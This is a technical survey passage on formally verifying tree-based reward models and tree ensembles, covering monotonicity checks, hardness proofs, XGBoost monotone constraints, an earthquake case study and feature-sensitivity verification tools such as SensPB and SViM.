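Bewley and colleagues write that reward trees give "significant scope" for verification, but they mean inspection by a person. They state no formal property, run no solver and prove nothing about a learned tree. The same is true of the 2021 and 2023 papers.

The researchers compared the tests in one 17-leaf Chase tree with the true reward formula. They also plotted the tree's predicted rewards against the true ones for the recorded time steps and found a correlation of 0.903. Finally, they looked at plots of 500 flights by the trained agent. The tree had learned to give a low reward below an altitude of 50, and the agent flew below that altitude in 8 of the flights. With real pilots, there would have been no true formula to compare the tree with.

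Two of their observations show where an exact check would help. Leaf 16 contained several recorded states with very low true rewards, and the researchers thought it should perhaps be split at an altitude of 50. If its box extends below 50, the tree does not penalise low flight everywhere, and one pass through the 17 boxes would produce a counterexample. Another leaf contained a single time step, taken from one of the best flights. It gave that flight's high reward to any state in its box, although the other aircraft was more than 73 units away and the ideal distance was 20.

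A proof that the tree always penalises low flight would not guarantee that the aircraft stays above 50. The agent chose actions by planning ten steps ahead with a neural model of the dynamics, and it could accept the penalty or fail to predict it. Proving the flights safe would require a closed-loop check of the agent, perhaps after distilling it into a tree as Bastani and colleagues did.

### Soft trees and the cost of hardening them

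Testing every threshold of every feature is impractical when the input is an image. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the yes-or-no tests with gradual ones, so that gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. A test sends input x to the left with probability

p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

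The weights w and the offset b are learned, and β controls how sharp the test is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. The reward is the average of all leaf values, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose a tree has a single test, r ≤ 4, where r is a response's risk, and gives a reward of 3 on the left and −1 on the right. A soft version that goes left with probability σ(4 − r) gives a reward of 4σ(4 − r) − 1, which is 1.92 at r = 3, 1 at r = 4 and 0.08 at r = 5. This reward changes continuously, so it is not constant on any box, and the exact methods for ordinary trees do not apply. Proofs about the hard tree do not apply to the soft one either. If a response is accepted when its reward is above zero, the hard tree rejects every response with a risk above 4, but the soft tree accepts risks up to about 5.1.

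Kalra and Brown harden a trained tree by using only the leaf with the highest probability, but the result is still not an ordinary tree. If the root goes left with probability 0.55, the left child splits evenly, and the right child goes to one of its leaves with probability 0.9, that leaf has a probability of 0.405 and each left leaf has 0.275. The hardened tree therefore uses a leaf on the right, although the root gives the left branch a higher probability. The borders between leaves depend on products of sigmoids, which linear constraints cannot express exactly.

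Following the more likely branch at each test would remove this problem. But each test combines many features, so the resulting regions would have slanted sides instead of being boxes. SMT and mixed-integer solvers can handle these regions, but the clique and box methods cannot. For Atari games, the tests also contain a small convolutional network, which a checker would have to encode.

The table compares the performance of agents trained on the soft reward, the hardened reward and a neural reward model. For the two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider, it gives the mean of the middle half of the results.

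| Task and measure | Soft | Hardened | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, mean reward out of 200 | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Grid of digits 0–3, % of optimal return | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Grid of digits 0–9, % of optimal return | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout, score | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Breakout with balanced tests, score | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, score | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |
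| Beam Rider with balanced tests, score | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

"Balanced tests" means that Kalra and Brown trained the tree to send about half of the inputs each way, because some leaves were unreachable. Hardening did not reduce performance on cart-pole, but reduced it by three to four percentage points on the digit grids. On Atari it usually lowered the score, though results varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. Kalra and Brown suspect that a hardened reward gives the agent too few intermediate signals to learn from.

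They too checked the trees by eye, and found faults that were not apparent from the scores. The cart-pole tree rewarded an upright pole but had no clear test for whether the cart was still on its track, because in the training data the pole nearly always fell first. Agents trained on this tree got the maximum score from the usual starting position. When they started at the edge of the track, they averaged 7.7 out of 200, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the neural reward model averaged 20.7 because it had the same fault, but the researchers could discover that fault only by training an agent.

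For the Atari games, the researchers looked at the screens that each test in the tree sent most strongly to either branch. In Beam Rider, the tree gave no reward for screens with the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy, probably because the same flash appears when the player loses a life. Looking at extreme examples can expose such a fault but cannot rule out others on screens that nobody viewed.

### A tree that chooses between two responses

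Li released a depth-3 tree for comparing two language model responses in January 2025, as part of the RLHFlow project. Each response gets five ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, and the tree uses the differences between the two responses' ratings to return the probability that the first response is better. To produce the ratings, Li retrained only the last layer of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a neural reward model.

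The model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, which tests how often reward models prefer the better response. It ranked first in the list Li published, ahead of the original Skywork model at 94.3. A smaller version based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.5, up from 93.1. These gains can't be credited to the tree alone, because Li also used new ratings and human preference data. The ranking is almost two years old, so it doesn't show how the model compares with current ones.

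Unlike the other reward models in this section, Li's tree gives a response no score of its own, so its choices could be circular. Suppose a tree of this kind prefers the more helpful response when helpfulness differs by more than 0.03, and otherwise prefers the more correct one. Take three responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3 |
| B | 3.02 | 2 |
| C | 3.04 | 1 |

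If response A beats B and B beats C on correctness, but C beats A on helpfulness, a system that picks the best of several responses could return any of the three, depending on the order of its comparisons. A checker can determine exactly whether Li's tree allows such cycles, because the tree has at most eight leaves and three comparisons can therefore reach at most 8³ = 512 combinations of leaves.

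### From text to attribute scores

As in the running example, a proof about Li's tree holds for every set of ratings, but it doesn't cover the network that produces them. If the tree is monotone in predicted helpfulness, a phrase that raises the prediction without helping the user can raise a response's chances but never lower them.

Near its root, Li's Gemma tree distinguishes helpfulness differences of about 0.03, less than 1% of the rating scale. A prediction error far too small for a human rater to notice can therefore send two responses close to such a threshold down different branches.

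The later paper *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) gives some idea of how large the errors may be. It tested how well reward models' internal representations capture six dimensions of preference. The Skywork model underneath Li's tree averaged 78.2 out of 100, with scores from 68.6 to 90.4 on the individual dimensions. The test did not include Li's retrained last layer, but that layer computes its ratings from the same network, so they are unlikely to be accurate to within 0.03.

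A rating can also fail to show why a response scored highly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) criticises explanations of reward models that use a fixed list of attributes, because they can miss scoring patterns that nobody thought to list. Its method compares responses with high and low rewards, proposes a specific feature that might explain the difference, and tests whether adding or removing that feature changes the reward. The same method could be used to look for wording that raises the helpfulness rating in Li's model.

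### Weighted rubrics, and a check nobody seems to have run

Recent work on interpretable rewards for language models has also used rubrics. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, September 2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates certainty. A language model scores each response on the 89 criteria most relevant to the experiments, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The reward contains no tree, and the paper's review of interpretable reward models does not mention trees.

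A weighted sum is even easier to check than a tree, because the reward rises with a criterion exactly when its weight is positive. Gaebler and colleagues use this property when they constrain the signs of weights on undesirable behaviour. They also require that a higher score on a criterion always mean more of the behaviour. Checking the weights cannot establish this, because it depends on the language model doing the scoring. They note that rubrics scored by language models are known to be exploitable under optimisation.

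No published study appears to have run a MILP, SMT or abstraction tool on a reward tree learned from preferences. The nearest work is Kumar's SMT check of an earthquake model against physical requirements, which used the same kind of formula that a reward tree would need. Such a check would take little computing power, since a tree with 17 leaves has only 136 pairs of leaves, which a laptop could compare almost instantly. But the reward-tree studies lacked a list of requirements, written before training, for a checker to test.

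## Proving that an output only rises or falls with a feature, 2020 to 2026

Monotonicity is one of the easier requirements to specify before training. A developer may not know how many points a response should lose for being risky, but can still require that more risk never raises the reward.

### One query over two copies of the model

Because a violation is a pair of inputs, the checker puts two copies of the ensemble into one formula. The first computes the reward R of a response (h, r, l), and the second computes the reward R′ of another response (h′, r′, l′). For the rule that reward never rises with risk, the formula adds

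h = h′, l = l′, r < r′, R < R′

and the allowed range of each feature. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the rule holds. Otherwise the solver returns two responses that differ only in risk, where the riskier one has the higher reward. For a feature that should raise the reward, the last condition becomes R > R′.

The running example breaks this rule, and its rewards at each level of risk show where:

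| | r ≤ 4 | 4 < r ≤ 7 | r > 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h ≤ 5, l ≤ 6 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| h > 5, l ≤ 6 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| h ≤ 5, l > 6 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| h > 5, l > 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The reward rises only when r crosses 7 and l is above 6, and it always rises by 1. So in every counterexample, the safer response has a risk above 4 and at most 7, and the riskier one has a risk above 7. Adding the constraint l ≤ 6 makes the formula unsatisfiable, which proves the rule for short responses. A mixed-integer program can use the same two copies to maximise R′ − R, which gives the size of the worst violation.

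In 2020, Devos and colleagues ran the two-copy query on models for which they could predict the answer. The data came from an example on the *Monotonic Constraints* page of XGBoost's documentation. The target is 5x₁ + sin(10πx₁) − 5x₂ − cos(10πx₂) plus a little noise, so it generally rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, but oscillates. An ordinary ensemble reproduces the oscillations, while one trained with monotone constraints smooths them out. The solver proved that the researchers' models were monotone. This confirms that the query works, but only on models with two features and at most 50 trees.

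Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues note in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) that a model is monotone in a set of features exactly when it is monotone in each of them separately. This is because one can get from a lower input to a higher one by raising one feature at a time, and the output never falls at any step. When a requirement covers several features, a checker can therefore run a separate, simpler query for each. This works only if every intermediate input is in the domain. If facts about the data rule some of them out, the checker has to compare the lower and higher inputs directly.

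*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes such a direct comparison for a rule-based score of how feasible an attack on an AI system is. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 3. The solver searches for two sets of security controls where the second is at least as strong in every respect but gets a higher feasibility score.

The condition that all other features stay equal is essential. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) calls the usual property, which includes this condition, weak monotonicity. It also defines a strong version, in which the other features may differ in any way. Developers rarely want the strong version for a reward, because the reward would have to ignore every other feature. If two responses are equally helpful, strong monotonicity in helpfulness applies in both directions, so their rewards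 must be equal even if one response is riskier.

### Why the check is hard in general

Deciding whether an ensemble is monotone is as hard as deciding whether a 3-SAT formula has no solution. The proof below is original to this report. It modifies the ensemble that Kantchelian and colleagues built from a list of m clauses. The output f(x) of their ensemble is m if the assignment x satisfies every clause and at most −1 otherwise.

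Add a new feature z, and give every tree a new root with the test z ≤ 0.5. The left branch is a leaf with the value 0. The right branch is the original tree with the sign of every leaf reversed. The sum of the new trees is

g(x, z) = 0 if z ≤ 0.5, and −f(x) otherwise

Raising z past 0.5 changes the output from 0 to −f(x), so the output falls exactly when f(x) is positive. The sum is therefore non-decreasing in z if and only if no assignment satisfies the formula. With the earlier clauses "a or b or c" and "not-a or b or not-c", setting a and b to true gives f = 2. Raising z then lowers the output from 0 to −2, so this ensemble is not monotone.

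Each new tree has only five leaves, and building them all takes little time, so a fast monotonicity checker for arbitrary ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Running the model twice is enough to confirm a violating pair, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Proving monotonicity is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

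### Checking one tree at a time

Checking each tree separately is much faster and sometimes enough. If no tree's output rises with risk, the sum of the outputs cannot rise with it either. Kumar proves this for any additive model and uses it to replace one query about 100 trees with 100 queries, each about a single tree.

A single tree can be checked by comparing pairs of leaves, without a solver. For risk, only pairs whose boxes overlap in every other feature need comparing, because two inputs that differ only in risk can't reach any other pair.

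In the running example, T1 passes because its value falls by 4 when r crosses 4 and does not otherwise change with r. T2 fails because its value rises from 1 to 2 when r crosses 7 in a long response.

A failed per-tree check is inconclusive by itself, because a tree can fail even though the ensemble is monotone. Suppose a third tree, T3, has the value 0 when r ≤ 7 and −2 otherwise. When r crosses 7, T2 rises by at most 1 and T3 falls by 2, so T1 + T2 + T3 never rises with risk, even though T2 fails on its own. In the 3-SAT construction, every tree fails on its own, whether or not the sum is monotone.

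T3 can compensate only if it falls at the same threshold. If it tested r ≤ 7.5 instead, the reward would still rise by 1 when r crossed 7 and would not fall until r crossed 7.5. As r increases, a tree's output can change only at that tree's own thresholds for r. So if one tree rises at a threshold that no other tree uses for r, the whole ensemble rises there too. T2's failure therefore proves that the original R is not monotone.

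By the same reasoning, an exact check can be split into smaller queries. For each threshold of r, the checker takes only the trees that test r at that threshold and searches for an input where their combined output rises. This saves a lot of work when most thresholds are distinct, but little when a library picks thresholds from a short list, since many trees then share each one.

A per-tree proof also holds despite rounding, which can invalidate a proof about an output bound. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if every tree's value for one input is at least as high as for another, the computed sum is at least as high, provided the values are added in the same order.

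### Monotone constraints during training

Boosting libraries can make every tree monotone as they build it. In XGBoost, the developer gives each feature a 1 for an increasing constraint, a −1 for a decreasing one or a 0 for none. Debian's *split_evaluator.h*, a source file from XGBoost 3.0.4 for running the library on accelerators such as GPUs, contains the mechanism. For an increasing constraint, it works like this:

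1. For each candidate test on the feature, the library calculates the values that the two children would have. If the left value is higher than the right, it sets the gain from that test to minus infinity, so it never chooses the test.
2. After adding a test on the feature, the library takes the midpoint between the two children's values. This becomes an upper limit for everything below the left child and a lower limit for everything below the right child.
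3. Children also inherit their parent's limits. If a calculated value falls outside them, the library moves it to the nearest limit.

Two inputs that differ only in the constrained feature follow the same path until a test on that feature separates them. The lower input then reaches a leaf whose value is at or below the midpoint, and the higher input reaches one whose value is at or above it. If no test separates them, they reach the same leaf. Every tree is therefore monotone in that feature, and so is their sum.

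With a decreasing constraint on risk, the library could still have produced T1. Its root test, r ≤ 4, might start with child values of 2 and −2, whose midpoint is 0. The final leaves stay on the required sides of that midpoint, with 1 and 3 above it on the left and −3 and −1 below it on the right. But the library would have rejected the test r ≤ 7 in T2, because that test gives the riskier responses a higher value.

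The midpoint rule is stricter than monotonicity requires. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, give an example in which the output must increase from left to right. The first test gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. A second test, on another feature, splits the right side into an upper leaf of 0.5 and a lower leaf of 0.8. Some points in the lower part of the left side have a true value of 0.7. The midpoint rule caps their predictions at 0.45, although the leaf directly to their right is 0.8.

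Auguste and colleagues propose two looser rules for the LightGBM library, which used the midpoint rule at the time. One caps the left side at the lowest value on the right, here 0.5. The other tracks which leaves lie opposite each other, so it can give those points their true value of 0.7, but it can take up to twice as long. On census income data, their best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at the best point, so the midpoint rule's unnecessary strictness did little harm on that dataset.

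According to XGBoost's documentation, the constraint can also leave trees unnecessarily shallow. The library's faster training methods consider only a limited number of thresholds, and the constraint may reject all of them. Allowing more candidate thresholds reduces the problem.

### Testing through a surrogate tree

Constraints guarantee monotonicity only if the training code implements them correctly. Sharma and Wehrheim trained ten LightGBM models with monotone constraints and found violations in two, confirming each violation by running the model. A developer who uses constraints should therefore still run the per-tree check on the finished model.

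The researchers found the violations with a method they call verification-based testing, which treats the model as a black box:

1. Run the model on random inputs and train a decision tree to predict its answers.
2. Encode this surrogate tree twice in an SMT formula and search for a pair of inputs that breaks monotonicity.
3. Vary the pair to get more candidates, by excluding the feature values already found or by reversing tests along the two paths.
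4. Run the original model on all the candidates. If any pair breaks monotonicity there too, report it. If none does, add the model's answers to the training data and train a new tree.

Sharma and Wehrheim tried verification-based testing on 90 models, from nine learning algorithms and ten datasets. It found violations in 68, including nine of the ten random forests and eight of the ten ordinary gradient-boosted ensembles. Random testing with spread-out test cases found violations in 58 models, and a standard property-testing tool found them in 42. Neither found the violations in the two faulty LightGBM models. Verification-based testing did, but it had to retrain its surrogate 18 times on average for one and 35 times for the other.

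If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the surrogate tree is monotone, but the original model may not be. For nine models, random testing or the property-testing tool found a violation that verification-based testing missed. All nine came from two datasets on which the learning algorithms had low accuracy, and Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the surrogate trees approximated these models less well. When the original model is a tree ensemble, a developer with access to its trees can encode them directly and get a proof. The surrogate is useful when the developer can't access the trees or the model isn't a tree ensemble.

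### Correcting the output instead of the model

A developer can also leave a non-monotone model as it is and correct its output. Sivaraman and colleagues developed this approach for neural networks. Applied to risk in the running example, it replaces the reward with the lowest reward the same response would get at any risk up to its own:

R*(h, r, l) = the minimum of R(h, r′, l) over all r′ ≤ r

For h = 8 and l = 9, the original reward goes from 4 to 0 to 1 as risk increases, while the corrected reward goes from 4 to 0 and stays there, so the system now rejects a response with a risk of 8. Taking the highest reward at any risk from r upwards would also give a monotone result, but the rewards would be 4, 1, 1, so the system would accept the response at a risk of 6 as well as 8. The minimum is therefore safer for a reward that must not encourage risk.

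Sivaraman and colleagues needed a solver to find these values for a network. The solver took a few seconds per prediction, but finding the worst violating pair anywhere in the domain took 48 minutes. A tree ensemble doesn't need a solver to correct one feature, because its output changes only at the thresholds. The program evaluates the model once in each interval of r up to the actual value and keeps the lowest result. To correct several features, it has to search over all of them jointly, because combining separate corrections may not give a monotone function.

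The correction had little effect on prediction quality in the tests. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, the network's mean squared error was 9.33, and the corrected versions had errors between 9.19 and 9.63.

### Four rules for an earthquake model

Kumar's study of the Christchurch earthquake, published in March 2026, is the most complete case study of monotonicity alongside other kinds of rules. The ground spread sideways at 42% of its 7,291 sites. The model is a boosted ensemble of 100 trees with a depth of 5 and 2,380 leaves in total. It predicts spreading from four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, ground slope and peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of shaking as a fraction of gravity, g.

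Kumar encoded the trees for Z3 and checked the four rules below. The table also includes an explainable boosting machine with monotone constraints on all four features. This type of model adds up step functions of one or two features each.

| Rule | Ordinary XGBoost | Constrained XGBoost | Fully constrained boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m | violated | violated | violated |
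| Stronger shaking never lowers the score | violated | proved | proved |
| No spreading beyond 2.5 km from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g | violated | violated | proved |
| The same, where the slope is also below 0.1% | violated | violated | proved |
| Test accuracy | 82.5% | 69.3% | 67.2% |

For the ordinary ensemble, the solver found each counterexample within a second, and the model's output confirmed each one. At one site, increasing the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15.

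Ordinary testing could easily have missed the violation of the distance rule. Kumar evaluated the model on a grid with 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion inputs. This took 184 seconds and found no violation, while Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations occur only at distances from 2.500 to 2.505 km and slopes below 0.05%, a region that lies between grid points.

A violation this narrow may be harmless in practice, and a rule that started at 2.51 km would apparently have held. The groundwater violation was clearly wider, because the model broke the groundwater rule at every threshold Kumar tried between 3 and 6 metres. It gave one site with groundwater at 5.65 metres a 91% probability of spreading.

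Kumar used that last site to test whether a standard explanation method, SHAP, would have revealed the fault. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features. It attributed +1.67 to the distance, +0.61 to the shaking, +0.52 to the slope and −0.12 to the groundwater. Groundwater had the smallest attribution, although it was the feature that made the prediction a violation. An engineer reading these values would see a site near a free face with strong shaking and a steep slope, and might find the prediction reasonable.

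SHAP correctly showed that groundwater had little influence on the score. Groundwater should have had far more, but SHAP could not identify this fault because it has no rule to compare its numbers with. For the shaking fault, a SHAP plot of many sites revealed the drop but could not prove that a corrected model was free of it.

Kumar then retrained the ensemble with monotone constraints, so that the score could only fall with groundwater depth and distance and only rise with shaking. The direct two-copy query proved the shaking rule in 480 seconds. Checking the 100 trees separately proved it in 0.6 seconds, about 800 times faster. This speed-up depends on the constraints, which make each tree individually monotone. Without them, a tree may fail its check, and the developer may then need the direct query.

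The other three rules still failed, because monotonicity controls the direction of a feature's effect but not the level of the output. Even with all four features constrained, the boosting machine predicted spreading at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres, with a probability of 50.3%. In the running example, suppose T2 gives every long response a bonus of 2, whatever its risk. The reward then never rises with risk, but a response with h = 8, r = 9 and l = 9 gets −1 + 2 = 1, and the system accepts it.

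Monotonicity can nevertheless make such rules much easier to check. If a model is monotone in every feature, its highest score over a box is at one corner, so a single evaluation is enough to check an output bound. For the groundwater rule, that corner is a site with groundwater just over 5 metres deep, zero distance to the free face, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. But slope was the only unconstrained feature in Kumar's constrained ensemble, so checking the rule there would take one evaluation for each interval of slope, with the other three features fixed at their worst values.

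### What the constraints cost

The constraints lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points. A model that always predicts "no spreading" would be right at 58% of the sites, so the constrained ensemble lost more than half of the original's advantage over that baseline. Kumar trained 33 variants, and none was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant. For this comparison, Kumar measured compliance with the shaking rule on 120 sampled profiles instead of proving it for every model.

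Monotonicity constraints usually reduce performance much less in credit scoring. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained models with and without constraints on five datasets, using the XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost libraries. The table gives the average drop in performance across the three libraries. AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, and the Brier score measures the error of its predicted probabilities.

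| Dataset | Training examples | Constrained features | Relative fall in AUC | Relative rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

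Koklev concludes that constraints hardly reduce predictive performance on large datasets and reduce it most on smaller ones with many constrained features. In the bankruptcy results, AUC fell only slightly but the predicted probabilities became considerably less accurate, so AUC alone can understate the loss. The German result is uncertain because the test set had only 300 borrowers.

These figures are not directly comparable with Kumar's, which measure accuracy. The constraints also differed in how well they fitted the data. Koklev chose each constraint by economic reasoning, checked its direction against the training data and left doubtful features unconstrained. Kumar imposed a rule that the Christchurch data appeared to contradict, since the unconstrained models had learned the opposite pattern in part of the range. A constraint that conflicts with the data will reduce performance more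 on test data from the same source.

Such a loss does not necessarily mean the constrained model is worse. Suppose a reward model learns from comparisons made by people who tend to overlook risk in long responses. A constraint on risk would stop the model from reproducing their mistake, which would lower its agreement with held-out choices by the same people.

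## Proving that a feature cannot change the outcome, and counting exceptions, 2021 to 2026

Monotonicity restricts the direction of a feature's effect, but a developer may want some features to have no effect at all. For example, if two responses are equally helpful and equally risky, the system should not accept one and reject the other because of their length. To prove that the system is insensitive to length, a checker has to show that no two responses that differ only in length receive different decisions.

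In the running example, length changes the decision only when h > 5 and r > 7. In that region, the reward is −1 for responses with l ≤ 6 and 1 for longer ones.

### From people in a test set to all possible people

Most of this research comes from the study of fairness, where the features in question are attributes such as sex, race or age. Individual fairness means that similar people should receive similar decisions. In *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021) call a classifier fair to a person if everyone similar to that person gets the same label. This is the robustness property with a different set of allowed changes, so they could check it with Silva, the box-based verifier.

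They had to adapt Silva to handle categories, which tree models usually store as one yes-or-no indicator per category. Suppose one tree adds 1 when the indicator for English is on, another adds 1 when the indicator for French is on, and every response is in one of these languages. Every real response gets a total of 1 from the two trees. A checker that lets both indicators be off finds an impossible response that gets 0, and wrongly reports that language matters. The adapted Silva considers only inputs with exactly one indicator on.

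Ranzato and colleagues also trained trees with a genetic algorithm that selects for both accuracy and fairness. On average, these trees were 35% to 45% fairer and 3.6% less accurate than ordinary ensembles. They measured fairness as the share of people in a test set whom the classifier treats fairly, so the fairness figures do not cover anyone outside that set.

That is a serious gap for minorities, who may hardly appear in the test data. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, instead look for conditions that guarantee the sensitive features cannot change the decision for any input that meets them. A verifier first finds a set of boxes that together contain every input whose decision could change. A second procedure then combines simple tests such as x ≤ 3 into conditions, starting with the shortest, and keeps those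 that overlap none of the boxes.

For length in the running example, the procedure would return two conditions, h ≤ 5 and r ≤ 7. Either one guarantees that length does not matter, and together they cover every response for which this is true. A user can stop the procedure early and still rely on the conditions found so far. In experiments on public datasets, Calzavara and colleagues found that a few simple conditions covered most of the inputs that the classifier treats fairly.

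### Hard even for one feature

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, proved that checking whether a single feature can change the decision is NP-complete even with trees of depth 3. The problem is hard even though only one feature changes, whereas every feature can change in robustness checking. Their proof resembles the reduction by Kantchelian and colleagues, with one tree per clause and a sum that is positive only if every clause is true. They add a clause that contains only a new variable z. When z is false, this clause is false, so the sum is negative whatever the other variables are. When z is true, the sum is positive exactly if the other variables satisfy the original clauses. Changing z alone can therefore flip the decision if and only if the original clauses have a solution.

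Comparing the same kind of ensemble with a model that always rejects shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether two ensembles ever disagree. A developer faces this problem when trying to prove that replacing one reward model with another will not change any decision.

The proof left open whether the problem is easier for shallower trees. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) showed that it is NP-hard even for stumps. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the integers in a list add up to k. Each integer u becomes a stump on its own yes-or-no feature, with the value u when the feature is on and 0 when it is off. One more stump, on a feature g, has the value −k − 0.5 when g is off and −k + 0.5 when g is on.

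If the chosen integers add up to s, the model's output is s − k − 0.5 or s − k + 0.5, depending on g. These two numbers have opposite signs only when s = k. For example, with the integers 3, 5 and 8 and the target k = 11, choosing 3 and 8 gives outputs of −0.5 and 0.5, so g flips the decision. If the target were 12, no choice would add up to it, and the model would be insensitive to g.

The result for stumps is less discouraging than the one for deeper trees, because subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. For example, if every leaf value is a multiple of 0.001 and none is very large, a program can keep a table of all the sums the other features can produce and check each one quickly. Varshney and colleagues also proved that the stump problem takes polynomial time when the number of features held fixed is bounded.

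### SensPB and the margin of confidence

A flipped decision matters less if the model was unsure about both inputs. Ahmad and colleagues therefore add a margin p. They convert the model's output R into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−R)), and look for a pair in which one input gets at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. In the running example, rewards of 1 and −1 become 73% and 27%. With p = 0.15, the thresholds are 65% and 35%, so this pair is a counterexample. With p = 0.3, they are 80% and 20%, and no two responses that differ only in length qualify.

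Their tool, SensPB, encodes the question as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over true-or-false variables. Each threshold has two variables, one for each input, as in a mixed-integer program with two copies of the model. Other variables record which nodes each input reaches.

Pseudo-Boolean solvers need whole-number coefficients, so SensPB multiplies each leaf value by a precision factor α and rounds it. It always rounds in the direction that makes a counterexample easier to find, so its proofs that none exists remain valid. A reported pair of inputs can miss the required outputs by up to (K + 1)/α, where K is the number of trees. In the experiments α was 10 × K, which allows an error of about 0.1, while p = 0.15 requires one output of at least 0.62 and the other of at most −0.62. Running the model on the pair shows whether it meets the margin.

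The table gives average times for checking one feature with p = 0.15 and a one-hour time limit. The SMT column shows times for a standard encoding solved with Z3. SensPB also uses Z3, so its advantage comes from its encoding.

| Dataset | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-RNA | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 50 | 6 | 14.9 s | timeout | timeout |
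| IJCNN1 | 60 | 8 | 331 s | timeout | out of memory |
| HIGGS | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | timeout | timeout |

SensPB also reached the time limit for some features in the last two datasets. The comparison with Veritas is uneven because Veritas searched for the largest possible difference between two outputs, while SensPB only had to determine whether a pair met the margin.

Larger margins can take much longer to check. On an IJCNN1 ensemble with 60 trees, SensPB took 17 seconds for p = 0.2 and 1,100 seconds for p = 0.4.

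Sensitivity to single features was common. At this margin, four of the 11 features in an ordinary breast cancer ensemble could each flip a decision, compared with two of 11 in an ensemble trained for robustness. In the Cod-RNA ensemble, each of the eight features could flip a decision.

### Leaves that the sensitive features cannot affect

The mixed-integer program from 2016 can solve the same problem with two copies of its variables. Varshney and colleagues found this slower than SensPB on average, and made it faster by identifying leaves that cannot contribute to a difference between the outputs. If no test on the path to a leaf uses a sensitive feature, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. The program can therefore set the two copies of that leaf's variable equal and drop the leaf from the constraint on the difference between the outputs.

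In the running example, T1 never tests length, so its leaves drop out. The two outputs can therefore differ only through T2, by at most 2. A margin of p = 0.3 requires one output to be at least 1.39 and the other at most −1.39, a difference of at least 2.77, so the solver can rule out a counterexample without considering T1. The new constraints follow from the old ones and leave the set of solutions unchanged, but with them the solver does not have to derive these facts by branching. The program also maximises the difference between the two outputs, which directs the search towards sensitive pairs.

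The resulting tool, SViM, settled each of the 1,290 test questions about yes-or-no classifiers within an hour. SensPB timed out on 205 of them and the plain mixed-integer program on 153. On average, SViM was about five times faster than SensPB and eight times faster than the plain program. It also handles models with more than two classes, where it was about 15 times faster than the plain program and again never timed out.

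The tested ensembles with 800 trees had an average depth of 4 or 5, and those with an average depth of 8 had 60 trees, so none matched the "800 trees of depth 8" mentioned in the paper's abstract. Letting up to five features vary at once did not slow SViM down, because fewer features then have to match between the two inputs.

### Counterexamples near real data

A sensitive pair may consist of inputs that would never occur. Varshney and colleagues show such a pair for an MNIST classifier, two meaningless blobs that the model labels 3 and 8. In a second, more informative pair, both images look like a 3, but changing 20 pixels makes the model label one of them 8.

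They use two methods to find realistic pairs. The first calculates the share of training examples in each interval between a feature's thresholds, then searches for the sensitive pair with the highest product of these shares. A mixed-integer solver can do this by maximising the sum of their logarithms. Because this method treats the features as independent, it can favour a combination of values that are each common but never occur together. The second uses an SMT solver to find boxes that are defined by up to three features and contain no training examples, then excludes them from the search.

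The researchers compared the methods by measuring the distance, ignoring the sensitive features, between the region containing the counterexample and the nearest data point. The average distance was 0.57 for the ordinary search, 0.26 with the first method, 0.31 with the second and 0.17 with both. In about 86% of cases, the region found using both methods was closer to the data than the one found by the ordinary search.

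The first method only changes which counterexample the solver prioritizes. It still searches the whole domain, so finding none proves that the model is insensitive. The second method removes part of the domain, so finding none proves insensitivity only for the inputs that remain.

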